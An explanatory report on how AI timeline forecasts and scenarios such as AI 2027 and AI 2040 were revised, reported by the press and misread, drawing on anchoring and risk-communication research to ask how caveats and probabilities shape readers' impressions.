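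Lifland told AXRP that the name AI 2027 led people to focus on timelines more than the team had anticipated. Some fixed on 2027 exactly, and some were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the team's median forecast. Kokotajlo says the team chose the title with the help of a survey, in which his own favourite was "What 2027 Looks Like", after his 2021 scenario. In hindsight he thinks only his third choice, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been an improvement. One reader objected to that title because the story has only about seven paragraphs on what superintelligence looks like. Others thought a vaguer title would have drawn less attention, which may well be true.

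### The dispute over the name

Well before the press took up the subject, a reader urged the authors to rename the scenario, perhaps to "If AI was 2027". The reader argued that the public would be slow to notice that the authors' forecasts had moved, and would then suspect them of changing their predictions to fit the evidence. Kokotajlo shared the worry but thought renaming was an inefficient way to draw attention to something the team had been saying from the start. He preferred to publish a second scenario, "AI 2032", based on Lifland's median, so that readers would see more than one date. Instead, the group's next big scenario was the prescriptive *AI 2040*, which left *AI 2027* as its only large predictive one.

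In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote on X that events were going somewhat slower than in the story and that he now expected AGI around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. Sriram Krishnan objected to the group keeping the name "AI 2027" after its forecast had moved. He was then a senior White House adviser on AI (South China Morning Post, *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position*, 2026).

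Krishnan had a point about the name, which was the only part of the scenario that many people would ever see. But a later median did not prove the original forecast wrong. In 2025 it was too early to say whether AGI would arrive in 2027. Lifland recalled on AXRP that even after the median moved later, Kokotajlo still gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

On 22 November, more than seven months after publication, the authors added a note to the foreword "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that 2027 had been only their most likely year. Most of the early visitors probably never saw the note.

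### How a delay of two years became seven

At the turn of the year the group released a new forecasting model, and newspapers reported that the authors had postponed the end of the world. *The Guardian*'s headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The *Daily Mirror* promised to reveal "exactly how long is left". In its clarification that January, the AI Futures Project listed three kinds of error:

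- *The Guardian*, *Inc.* and the *Daily Mirror* implied that the authors had been confident about 2027.
- *The Guardian*, *The Independent*, *The Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* compared the old most likely year with the new model's output. *The Washington Post* also compared it with Kokotajlo's new median.
- The same four papers presented the model's default output as Kokotajlo's view, although it used Lifland's estimates, which gave later dates.

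The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* shows what readers were told. It reported that the authors now expected AI to be able to code by itself in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027", and superintelligence to arrive in 2034. It also quoted Kokotajlo's statement that the team's timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication. This contradicts the comparison a few lines earlier, but a reader would have to know what a median is to notice.

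The size of the delay depends heavily on which numbers one compares. Where the authors gave only a year, the calculation below uses the middle of that year, as they do.

| Comparison | April 2025 | January 2026 | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most likely year for AGI | about 2027 | 2028 or 2029 | 1 to 2 years |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | about 2.5 years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | about 3.5 years |
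| Superintelligence in the story, then in the press | 2027 | 2034 | about 7 years |

The authors had changed their minds by more than a trivial amount, but over half of the seven-year gap came from comparing different statistics from different people.

The new figure on the model's website was the result of a single run with every input set to its median value. That result can differ a lot from an ordinary median, taken over thousands of runs with varying inputs. Lifland gave AXRP a similar example of how medians can be misread. His medians for automated coding and for AGI were about three years apart, but his median for the time between the two events was only about 1.25 years. Both steps could take very long, and adding two lopsided distributions pushes the later median back. A journalist who subtracts one date from the other would therefore overstate his median for the gap.

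The AI Futures Project accepted some of the blame, conceding that it had not reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently. The website stated whose estimates it was using, but journalists naturally attributed the number to Kokotajlo, who is better known. The group later made his estimates the default.

### Later, then earlier

The public first heard of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's AGI forecasts just after the predicted dates had stopped getting earlier. Kokotajlo's median was around 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by November 2020 and 2027 when he joined OpenAI in late 2022. Lifland's forecast went from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 when AI 2027 was published.

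The table shows their medians since then. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. The AGI figures for April 2026 follow from the authors' statement that those medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo, AGI | Lifland, AGI | Kokotajlo, automated coder | Lifland, automated coder |
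| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – | – |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 | – | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | – | – |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2029 | mid-2033 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | – | – | November 2027 | January 2030 |

During the first half of this period, a reader remarked that the team added a delay every time it discussed its timelines, and that this gave him little confidence in its ability to predict anything. The complaint is understandable, but any forecast of this kind moves somewhat later as time passes without AGI, even if the forecaster learns nothing else. The invented forecast at the start of this report has a median of 2030. If 2028 ends without AGI and nothing else changes, the forecaster has to drop the 30% assigned to 2027 and 2028. Half of the remaining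 70% is 35%, so the new median is where the old running total reaches 65%. That is after 2030, because the total at the end of 2030 is only 57%.

This explains only a small part of what happened in 2025, because the authors assigned little probability to those months. Lifland attributes his own delays mainly to corrections to the first model and then to early results from the second.

In the spring, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reversed direction and moved their forecasts earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" METR had found that the length of coding tasks AI can complete was still growing quickly. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by the new model Claude Opus 4.6 that he changed his assumption about what an automated coder would need to manage, from tasks that take a human three years to tasks that take one year.

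In August the AI Futures Project described its timelines as only slightly shorter. Its ranges remained wide, with Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the arrival of an automated coder running from January 2027 to April 2030 and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November, under a full title that ends "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". They all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development down by much. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers with no humans over the best human researchers in the world with no AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, then the most bullish of them, had given even odds of this happening before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all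 white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

The main reason was a report in which METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translated this into a speedup of 1.7 times due to AI, which they estimated had come five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4%.

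This is a big revision to base mostly on one report, especially as METR would not have been surprised by an overall speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. But several simpler methods gave similar dates. Extending recent trends in a straight line, or extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated, put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. The authors published quickly, warned that the modelling might contain errors and could not determine why their earlier model had been wrong.

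### A year is heard as a deadline

The title may therefore turn out to be right, but the authors could not have known that when they chose it. Toby Ord's objection in "Broad Timelines", written for Forethought, applies whichever year proves right. Academics may hope that people take a named year as a median, he writes, but most people take it as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining" that nothing has happened.

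Ord's example is Kokotajlo's AGI forecast from early 2026. Kokotajlo considered 2028 the most likely year, but put the chance of AGI by then at only 27%. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord thinks almost everyone who heard this forecast summed up as "four years" would understand something like "between three and five years".

That reading would badly mislead an official. Ord splits the same forecast by presidential term, giving a 28% chance that AGI arrives in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later still. Three to five years from early 2026 means 2029 to 2031, which falls almost entirely within the next term, so the chance that AGI arrives in that period is at most about 35%. An official who prepared only for those years would probably be preparing for the wrong ones. Ord imagines a smart policymaker finally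 understanding the forecast and summarising it as "you have no idea when it will happen". He thinks this undersells the forecast but is still a much better summary than "four years".

Ord also says that newspapers reported *AI 2027* as a sharp prediction when the authors had intended an illustrative scenario. Ord is right about the newspapers, but the authors did mean it as a prediction, though a very uncertain one.

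At least one reader responded to *AI 2027* by publishing his own predictions. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt says he pictured himself at Christmas 2027, "sipping eggnog and gloating" about how right he had been, then realised that this wouldn't count unless he published his predictions first. *AI 2027*'s authors had hoped for this kind of response. Lunt would probably have had less reason to write if the title had not included a year.

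### Do false alarms destroy trust?

Ord fears that if 2027 passes quietly, people will write off the authors and everyone else who warns about AI. Nobody has tested this for AI forecasts, but researchers have studied false alarms about the weather. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter examined American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher in places where the share of false warnings had been one standard deviation higher. This is consistent with people having stopped taking cover, although the study measured casualties and not behaviour.

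A single mistake seems to do less damage. In 1996, South Carolina officials told coastal residents to evacuate before two hurricanes within a couple of months, but both struck North Carolina. The geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed residents afterwards and found little sign that the first false alarm had discouraged people from leaving before the second storm.

The psychologists Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested the effect in the laboratory. Participants repeatedly decided whether to salt a town's roads against ice, with advice from a computer that was sometimes wrong. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, and slightly reducing the rate made no significant difference. Including a probability in the forecast helped more, as participants then followed the advice more often and made better decisions.

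If AI forecasts work the same way, one missed date would hurt less than Ord fears, several in a row would hurt more, and people would forgive a "20% by 2027" more easily than a bare "2027". But people may react more harshly to missed AI forecasts. Those who evacuate for nothing can see on television that the hurricane hit someone else, while nobody has seen an AI take over. Companies and politicians who oppose regulation also have an interest in reminding people of the missed date, and no one has a similar interest in discrediting the weather service.

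The reaction will also depend on what else has happened by then. One commenter told Kokotajlo not to worry about the title, arguing that if AI is plainly transforming the world by the end of 2027, nobody will care that the story was a year or two early, and if it isn't, calling it "AI 2029" would not have helped. This argument is persuasive for people who follow AI closely, but less so for someone who remembers only that some experts expected humanity to lose control in 2027.

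The November update commits the authors to 2027 more firmly than the original scenario did, so they have more to lose if the forecast appears to fail. They also made the forecast conditional on no deliberate slowdown, and they call for one in the same post. If governments or companies do slow AI down and 2027 passes without a superhuman researcher, the forecast will not have been wrong. But the public missed a footnote about medians in 2025 and could easily miss this condition too.

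### Did readers update in the right direction?

Lifland told AXRP that the attention to the date was partly good, because many people came to believe that AGI "could happen quickly", which is what the team was trying to convey. By the authors' own forecasts, these readers moved in the right direction. Someone who had expected AGI in 2060 was about thirty years from both Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians. If she came away expecting it in 2027, she was one year from Kokotajlo's and four from Lifland's.

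But Lifland has no survey to support this, and he is more likely to hear from readers the scenario convinced than from those who stopped reading. An early date can also put people off. In Menon and Zhang's experiment on job losses, only the most distant date, 2060, significantly raised worry. One commenter warned the authors that some sceptics were treating the boldness of "2027" as a reason to believe the opposite.

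The press coverage of January 2026 probably did more harm than the title, at least by the authors' standards. The title made people expect AGI somewhat too early. The headlines then suggested that the danger was seven years further off, when Kokotajlo's median had moved later by two and a half years and was about to start moving earlier again. A reader who trusted both would have changed her estimate from 2027 to 2034, but ten months later the authors would have considered 2027 the better estimate.

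## Do caveats correct the impression a scenario leaves?

Kokotajlo and his co-authors attached several caveats to the date in *AI 2027*, and many readers still took 2027 as the year the team expected. Perhaps caveats don't work, or perhaps these were the wrong ones. A caveat can take at least three forms:

- A general disclaimer tells readers how to take the text, for example "This is a scenario, not a prediction."
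- A numerical statement of uncertainty tells them how sure the writer is, for example "I give this a 20% chance by the end of 2027."
- A described alternative shows them what else could happen, such as a second ending or a story in which AGI arrives in 2040.

Readers can also misjudge what the writer believes or what will happen. Someone who reads "not a prediction" may understand that the writer doesn't expect AGI in 2027 but still move her own estimate from 2050 to 2035 because of the story. Psychologists who study anchoring have mostly worked on the second mistake.

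### Warning people about anchors

In *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996) asked 408 students to estimate how many doctors the local phone book listed. Most of the students first copied a large, meaningless ID number and compared it with the number of doctors. Students who never received an ID number guessed 219 on average. A group that had received one, but had not yet read any warning, guessed 745.

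Other groups read that a number in people's heads can affect their later answers, and were asked not to let this happen. Three of these groups were told before making the comparison that large numbers push estimates up. Their averages ranged from 487 to 539, more than twice 219. The warnings may have helped a little, but the differences between the groups with an ID number were not statistically significant, regardless of the warning's content or timing.

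One group read a false warning that large numbers push estimates down. It averaged 641, significantly more than the three groups with the accurate warning. The students apparently tried to correct themselves in the direction the warning suggested, but they didn't know how far to go. Wilson and colleagues argue that people can't fully undo a bias unless they know its size, which a warning doesn't include. According to *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, people are also typically uncertain which way to adjust from a number that someone has given them.

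Readers can't tell from the caveat "This is a scenario, not a prediction" whether the writer expects AGI before or after the date in the story, or whether the difference is one year or thirty. They can work out both from "Our medians are 2028 and 2031."

The students also thought the warning applied mainly to other people. On a scale where 5 meant "no effect", they rated the number's influence on themselves at 5.2 and its influence on others at 5.5. Those who reported no effect on themselves still guessed 365 on average. In another experiment, students who could win a dinner for two by answering accurately felt less influenced by the number than others, but were influenced just as much. People who read a lot of AI forecasts may likewise assume a disclaimer is meant for more gullible readers.

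*When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring* (Epley and Gilovich, 2005) describes an experiment that looked more encouraging. The researchers questioned 48 people at a Boston train station. For some questions, people tend to supply their own anchor, as when they estimate the freezing point of vodka by starting from that of water. For others, the researchers supplied the anchor, for example by asking whether the telephone dates from before or after 1920. A warning led people to adjust further from their own anchors, but not from the researchers'.

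Even this result offered scenario writers little hope, because a date in a story comes from someone else. Later studies have not confirmed it. Smith and Norris (2019), in *Forewarning Does Not Increase Adjustment From Self-Generated Anchors*, repeated the experiment with 599 people in three samples. The warning slightly increased adjustment in one sample, made no difference in another and reduced adjustment in the third. Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2024), in *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*, ran three more replications with 657 people and found no evidence that warnings help with either kind of anchor. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, a record of replications, also lists a failed replication of a 2006 follow-up study.

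### Arguing against the number

People do better when they have to think of reasons why the anchor is wrong. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, sent an experimenter to German garages and car dealers with a ten-year-old Opel. He told 60 mechanics and dealers that he thought it should sell for about 2,800 marks, or about 5,000, and asked whether this was too high or too low. With half of them, he added that a friend disagreed with the figure, and asked what argued against it. Then he asked all of them what the car was worth. These are their average estimates in marks:

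| | After hearing 2,800 | After hearing 5,000 | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No counterarguments | 2,520 | 3,563 | 1,043 |
| Counterarguments first | 2,783 | 3,130 | 347 |

The counterarguments shrank the gap by two thirds, and the anchoring index calculated from these averages fell from 0.47 to 0.16. With only 15 experts in each group, the true reduction could be much smaller or larger. Mussweiler and colleagues also describe an experiment by Chapman and Johnson in which people estimated a Republican's chances of winning the next presidential election. Listing a single reason against the anchor eliminated its effect.

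A second experiment by Mussweiler and colleagues weakens the case that the method corrects anchoring. They showed 31 students supposedly random anchors of 20% and 80%, then asked how likely Chancellor Kohl was to win the next German election and how likely Oskar Lafontaine was to become a candidate. Some students listed three reasons why the event would happen, some listed three reasons why it wouldn't, and some listed none. The reasons moved estimates up or down regardless of the anchor, and the gap between estimates made after high and low anchors did not change significantly.

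The counterarguments seem to have pushed estimates the other way without removing the anchor's effect, so they can also push too far. Students who saw 80% and argued against the event ended up 0.38 standard deviations below students who saw 20% and argued for it, though with ten students per group that difference could easily be chance. But someone who has just finished *AI 2027* and then lists reasons why AGI might take longer will probably move her estimate later, even if the story's date was right or she already expected AGI in 2100. This makes her more accurate only if her estimate was too early.

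Mussweiler and colleagues based the method on the theory that anchors work through selective recall. That theory has held up poorly since, but the method may still be useful. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* finds weaker anchoring in experiments that included some attempt to reduce it. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* tested such attempts directly and also found that they reduced anchoring.

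People usually think an outcome more likely after explaining how it could happen. In *Multiple Explanation* (1995), Edward Hirt and Keith Markman largely removed this tendency by having some participants also explain how a second outcome could happen. Any plausible alternative worked, even if it wasn't the opposite of the first outcome, because explaining it prompted people to think of still others. An implausible alternative did not help.

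This suggests that a described alternative has to be believable and differ on the point readers are likely to get wrong. A second ending with the same dates, like the one in *AI 2027*, can't correct readers' impression of the timing.

In most of these experiments, people came up with the arguments or explanations themselves. In the experiments on multiple scenarios, people who read several finished scenarios often stayed just as confident. The evidence is therefore stronger for asking readers to think of another future than for giving them one.

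### Trust and interest

Writers may leave out their uncertainty because they expect that admitting it will make readers trust them less. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether it does in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). They ran five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read figures on topics such as migration, presented alone, with a numerical range, or with a statement that the true figure could be higher or lower. They noticed the uncertainty in both forms. The range barely reduced their trust in the figure or its source, and the verbal statement reduced it a little more.

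A numerical caveat may therefore reduce trust less than a vague one, and it tells readers more. But these ranges were mostly narrow and described the present. An 80% interval for the arrival of AGI can span decades, and people in the climate experiments took a wide range as a sign that the scientists were unsure.

Adding numbers might also weaken anchoring on the story's date. A meta-analysis of legal decisions, quoted by Palo Alto University, found that anchoring seems to be weaker when several salient numbers are present, but that data on ways to reduce anchoring are scarce. Wilson and colleagues found that an anchor affected students' first answer but not their later ones, and suggested that by then the students had two competing numbers in mind. If this is right, printing both Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians next to "2027" would reduce anchoring more than printing either median alone.

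Caveats don't seem to bore people either. Lewis Bott and colleagues (2019) gave participants science news with or without a caveat, such as a sentence calling for further research. They state the result in their title, *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*.

But journalists often leave caveats out. In a related trial with British press offices, Rachel Adams, Bott and colleagues (2019) added statements to health press releases about whether the research could show cause and effect. About a fifth of news stories included such a statement when the press release did, and practically none did otherwise. Journalists were no less likely to cover releases that had caveats. The press offices didn't always accept the changes, so the releases with and without caveats may have differed in other ways. Still, writers can expect most newspapers to drop their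 caveats and few to add missing ones.

Specific caveats may have more effect than general ones. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, showed 500 Americans conversations in which a chatbot gave health advice. One group saw only the usual line at the bottom of the screen, "AI can make mistakes". The others first went through cards that each described a specific risk with an example. Trust in AI for health information averaged 3.13 out of 5 with the general line and 2.73 with the cards, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general AI risks.

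The cards did not make people more confident in deciding when to rely on AI. Average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without, a difference that could be chance. Participants also had to wait five seconds at each card and rate its importance, so the cards may have worked as much because people paid attention to them as because they were specific. Since everyone saw at least the general line, the experiment can't show whether that line had any effect. It suggests that a specific caveat can make readers warier, but readers who are warier of a forecast may still not know what to believe instead.

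### "A scenario, not a prediction"

On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published a story about an economic crisis caused by AI, co-written with Alap Shah. It takes the form of a memo from June 2028, when AI agents have replaced large numbers of office workers, American unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500 share index is down 38% from its peak in October 2026. OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* reproduces the opening, which includes a prominent disclaimer, "What follows is a scenario, not a prediction." The writers added that their only aim was to model a possibility that few people had explored.

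The next day the S&P 500 fell 1%, the Dow Jones 1.7% and the Nasdaq 1.1%, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/23/2026* (2026), which mentioned President Trump's new tariffs first and fears about AI second. Other commentators gave Citrini more of the blame:

- TheStreet Pro called the memo the primary reason for the selling, while noting that its authors had clearly said it wasn't a prediction.
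- Horner (2026), in *Dow Drops 821 Points on AI, Tariff Concerns*, listed the tariffs, new programming features that Anthropic had announced for Claude Code, and the Citrini memo.
- Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) thought this might be the first market dip partly caused by "a self-published work of fiction".

The disclaimer came through better in the text of articles than in their headlines. Fortune (2026) called the memo "financial fiction" in its opening sentence, before reporting that the trading firm Citadel Securities had used current economic data to rebut it. IBTimes UK's *Ken Griffin's Citadel Securities Debunks Citrini's Terrifying 2028 AI Doomsday Prediction* also called it financial fiction in the text, but called it a prediction in the headline. The headline of Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026) said the S&P 500 was "to drop 38%" by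 June 2028, as if Citrini had forecast it. A few articles can't show how common this was, but anyone who saw only those two headlines would have thought the memo was a forecast, which Citrini had denied.

In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman compares the memo to the 1938 radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, which he says panicked thousands of Americans even though the programme occasionally told listeners that it was a drama. Media historians have since argued that newspapers greatly exaggerated the panic, so his example may itself be a good story that people mistook for fact. Krugman is more careful about the market, and says it is always hard to know why prices move on a given day.

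Even if the memo caused the whole fall, that would not show that investors ignored the disclaimer. Suppose they had not considered a crash of 38% from current prices, and the memo persuaded them that it had a 2.6% chance of happening. Their expected loss would be 0.026 × 38%, or about 1%, which is how much the S&P 500 fell. Since investors demand extra return for bearing the risk of a crash, an even smaller rise in the probability they assigned to one could have been enough. Others may have sold because they expected less careful readers to sell.

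At least one firm, Aberdeen Investments, added a scenario inspired by the memo to the list of things that could go wrong in its *Global Macro Research*. The scenario is called "AI eats all the jobs" and uses economics the firm considered more coherent than the memo's. The list includes probabilities, such as 15% for a collapse in AI spending. They add up to more than 100%, which is legitimate because several of the shocks could happen within the same three years.

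Citrini's memo carried a prominent disclaimer, but some journalists still reported its scenario as a prediction. We can't tell whether the disclaimer changed what investors believed, because nobody published the same memo without one. A researcher could test this by giving the memo to two groups, with the disclaimer for only one, and asking both how likely the crash is and how likely they think Citrini considers it. The disclaimer might well change people's estimates of Citrini's view more than their own view of the crash.

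### Careless readers or buried caveats?

In online discussions of *AI 2027*, people have disagreed about who is at fault when readers ignore caveats. One complaint is that readers ignore the dozen limitations listed in a rough forecast and then accuse its writers of claiming to be rigorous. Critics reply that what readers ignore depends on how forecasters present their results. They argue that a title such as "AI 2027–2047" would have made the uncertainty harder to overlook, though one critic thought even this range too narrow, because both main forecasters' 80% intervals for superintelligence span more than a century. Others objected that the team presented the scenario as research by leading experts, which encouraged readers to trust it more than the footnotes justified.

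The complaint about readers has some merit. The students in the phone book experiment read an explicit warning minutes before they answered, and the number still affected their answers. Citrini put its disclaimer in the opening lines, but journalists still described its scenario as a prediction in headlines. Moving a general disclaimer from a footnote to the top of the page would therefore help less than the critics may hope.

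But the critics are right that authors have some control, because the kind of caveat matters. Good evidence shows that warning people about an anchor does little to protect them from it, and no experiment shows that "not a prediction" corrects the impression a story leaves. The evidence for numerical statements is better. Readers notice them, they reduce trust only slightly, and participants in the road-salting experiment made better decisions when the forecast included a probability. However, statistics fade from people's beliefs faster than stories do, so the story may still influence readers after the number has stopped doing so.

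Considering alternatives has the best evidence that it changes people's estimates, provided that the alternative is plausible and people think about how it could happen. Most of that evidence comes from studies of used cars, elections and other subjects on which people can easily think of arguments. Someone who has just read her first account of superintelligence may not be able to think of any reason why it would take longer than the account says, so the writer would need to suggest some.

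## How should a scenario about AI risk be presented?

In the introduction to its later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), the AI Futures Project calls the story "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". Unlike most scenario writers, the group also distinguishes the plan, which it recommends but doesn't expect to happen, from the plan's effects, which it offers as predictions. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI down, and real GDP grows by about 50% in 2032. The group forecasts enormous growth if the deal goes ahead.

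This label helps critics see which claims to challenge as predictions. Hamamoto (2026) reports in *What Is AI 2040?*, a consultant's guide to the scenario, that James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute doubted that any realistic scenario includes 50% growth in a single year. His objection is fair because the growth is one of the predicted effects.

It is less clear whether China's agreement is part of the plan or an effect of it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that America makes only good choices in the story, while everyone else behaves naturally. That would make China's agreement a prediction, but the scenario's label doesn't make this clear.

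The AI policy commentator Séb Krier complained that scenarios blur descriptions, predictions and recommendations into one story, and that their detail can make them look more coherent than they are. Zvi lists a similar objection in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the Plan A team rejects most of Krier's criticism but wishes it had done better on this point. The team had written a supplement on the plan's assumptions partly to separate the kinds of claim, and it considers the problem inherent in the scenario format.

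### Five plans and their odds

The group also compares Plan A with four other American strategies. Plan S, an indefinite halt to frontier AI development, has no separate estimates. Hamamoto gives these figures for the rest, from a supplement that splits Plan C in two:

| Plan | Authors' odds that it happens | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI if the US tries it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: verified slowdown with China | 3–15% | 72% |
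| B: sabotage China's AI projects | 8–15% | 50% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 8–25% | 45% |
| C: the leading company slows down by itself | 10–20% | 40% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | 25–50% | 25% |

The odds are the range across five authors, and the last column is Eli Lifland's estimate. The table shows readers that the group considers its favourite plan improbable, which they would not guess from a 90-page story in which the plan works. The group also shows how much its members disagree. Their estimates of the chance of a misaligned takeover under Plan C run from about 20% to about 70%, a spread like the one Sherman Kent's colleagues concealed by using the phrase "serious possibility".

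The probabilities attached to a scenario are easy to confuse. Hamamoto first reported 42% as the team's estimate of the plan's chance of success, but later corrected this. The 42% is Lifland's estimate of the chance of a great future if the United States attempts Plan A. Multiplying it by the 3–15% chance that Plan A happens gives a 1–6% chance of a great future by that route. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, report odds of 5–20% for Plan A "or something like it". That wording covers more possibilities than Plan A alone, so the higher range doesn't necessarily mean that anyone became more hopeful.

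### Stories without odds, odds without stories

The Centre for Future Generations considered giving its ten endings probabilities but decided against it, saying it wanted policymakers to appreciate each future and the decisions that could lead there, without ranking them. Instead, it puts the assumptions before each story. The story in which AI reaches a plateau, for example, assumes that high-quality training data runs out and AI agents keep failing at long tasks. A reader who rejects either assumption can discount that story. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* similarly asked for a list of the political assumptions behind the plan.

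Writers who leave out the odds may still make claims about likelihood. One of the Centre for Future Generations' key takeaways is that "non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely". Readers can't tell whether this means 20% or 1%, and they can't work it out from the number of endings.

*AI Scenarios 2030*, from the UK Government Office for Science, states that its scenarios are not predictions and that the future may involve elements of all of them. The second point makes this more helpful than a bare disclaimer, because it discourages readers from picking one scenario as the true one. International bodies have also avoided giving odds. The second International AI Safety Report, written by more than 100 experts under Yoshua Bengio and published in February 2026, treats a slowdown, continued progress and a dramatic acceleration by 2030 as plausible. The OECD describes four paths to 2030, in which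 progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates.

An official doesn't need to know how likely each scenario is if one plan works well in all of them. But Convergence Analysis expects most plans to work in some scenarios and fail in others, and then someone has to decide which scenarios are more likely.

Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has repeatedly asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public for numerical forecasts. One question describes scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and outcompetes any human software engineer. The question asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled this scenario, but the institute first reported the experts' answer, 23%, as the probability of the scenario. It changed the wording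 after readers pointed this out.

The share of a panel that an expert expects to choose a scenario can differ greatly from the probability she gives that scenario. Suppose she puts the chance of rapid progress at 10%, and expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. Her expected share is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 15%, or 21.5%, more than twice her probability.

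The panel's forecast for AGI is a better model because it includes a range. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. A headline saying "experts expect AGI by 2050" would omit that condition. For a single forecaster with these views, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 would be 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. It would reach 50% in about 2057, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%.

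Forecasters can also estimate how likely one event in a scenario is to lead to another. With the institute's help, METR (2025) asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how likely AI progress would be to become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. Readers who doubt that AI will match the researchers by then can still use the estimates.

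Summary numbers can hide the outcome a warning is about. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* plots AI risks using experts' probabilities for five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). In its worked example, the average severity is 2.55, the chance of at least substantial harm is 50%, and the chance of catastrophe is 5%. A hypothetical second risk with a 45% chance of minor harm, a 55% chance of substantial harm and no chance of catastrophe would have the same average severity and a higher chance of at least substantial harm. It would therefore look slightly worse on the chart than the risk with a 5% chance of catastrophe.

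### How a high-emissions pathway became "business as usual"

Climate scientists have seen readers treat an extreme scenario as a forecast. In 2011 they published four pathways for greenhouse gases to give climate modellers common inputs. The highest, RCP8.5, is named for the 8.5 watts per square metre of extra heating the planet would receive in 2100. Keywan Riahi and colleagues based it on a world with a large population, slow technological progress, heavy coal use and no climate policy.

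RCP8.5 was the only RCP based on a scenario without climate policy, so researchers who wanted to show what climate policy could prevent often compared it with a low pathway. Many called RCP8.5 "business as usual", but most published scenarios without climate policy had lower emissions. The label made one possible future without climate policy sound like the one to expect if we carried on as we were.

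In a 2020 comment in *Nature*, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters asked researchers to stop presenting the high-emissions scenario RCP8.5 as the likely outcome. They wrote that it would require about five times as much coal use by 2100, and that existing policies pointed to about 3 °C of warming, not the 5 °C that people associated with it. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied the same year that RCP8.5 had closely matched total emissions since 2005 and was still useful for planning to mid-century. Both arguments can be right, because the emissions pathways differ much less in their early decades than in 2100. In 2021 the IPCC gave emissions as high as RCP8.5's a low likelihood, but it continued to use such scenarios to study large changes.

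Writers on AI use "business as usual" in different senses. MIT FutureTech contrasts it with a scenario of "pragmatic mitigations", so it roughly means that nobody does much more about the risks. Convergence Analysis describes a set of scenarios by the economist Anton Korinek in which "business as usual" is the alternative to AGI arriving in about 5 or 20 years. A journalist who treated these as the same scenario could report that AI will cause serious harm even without AGI.

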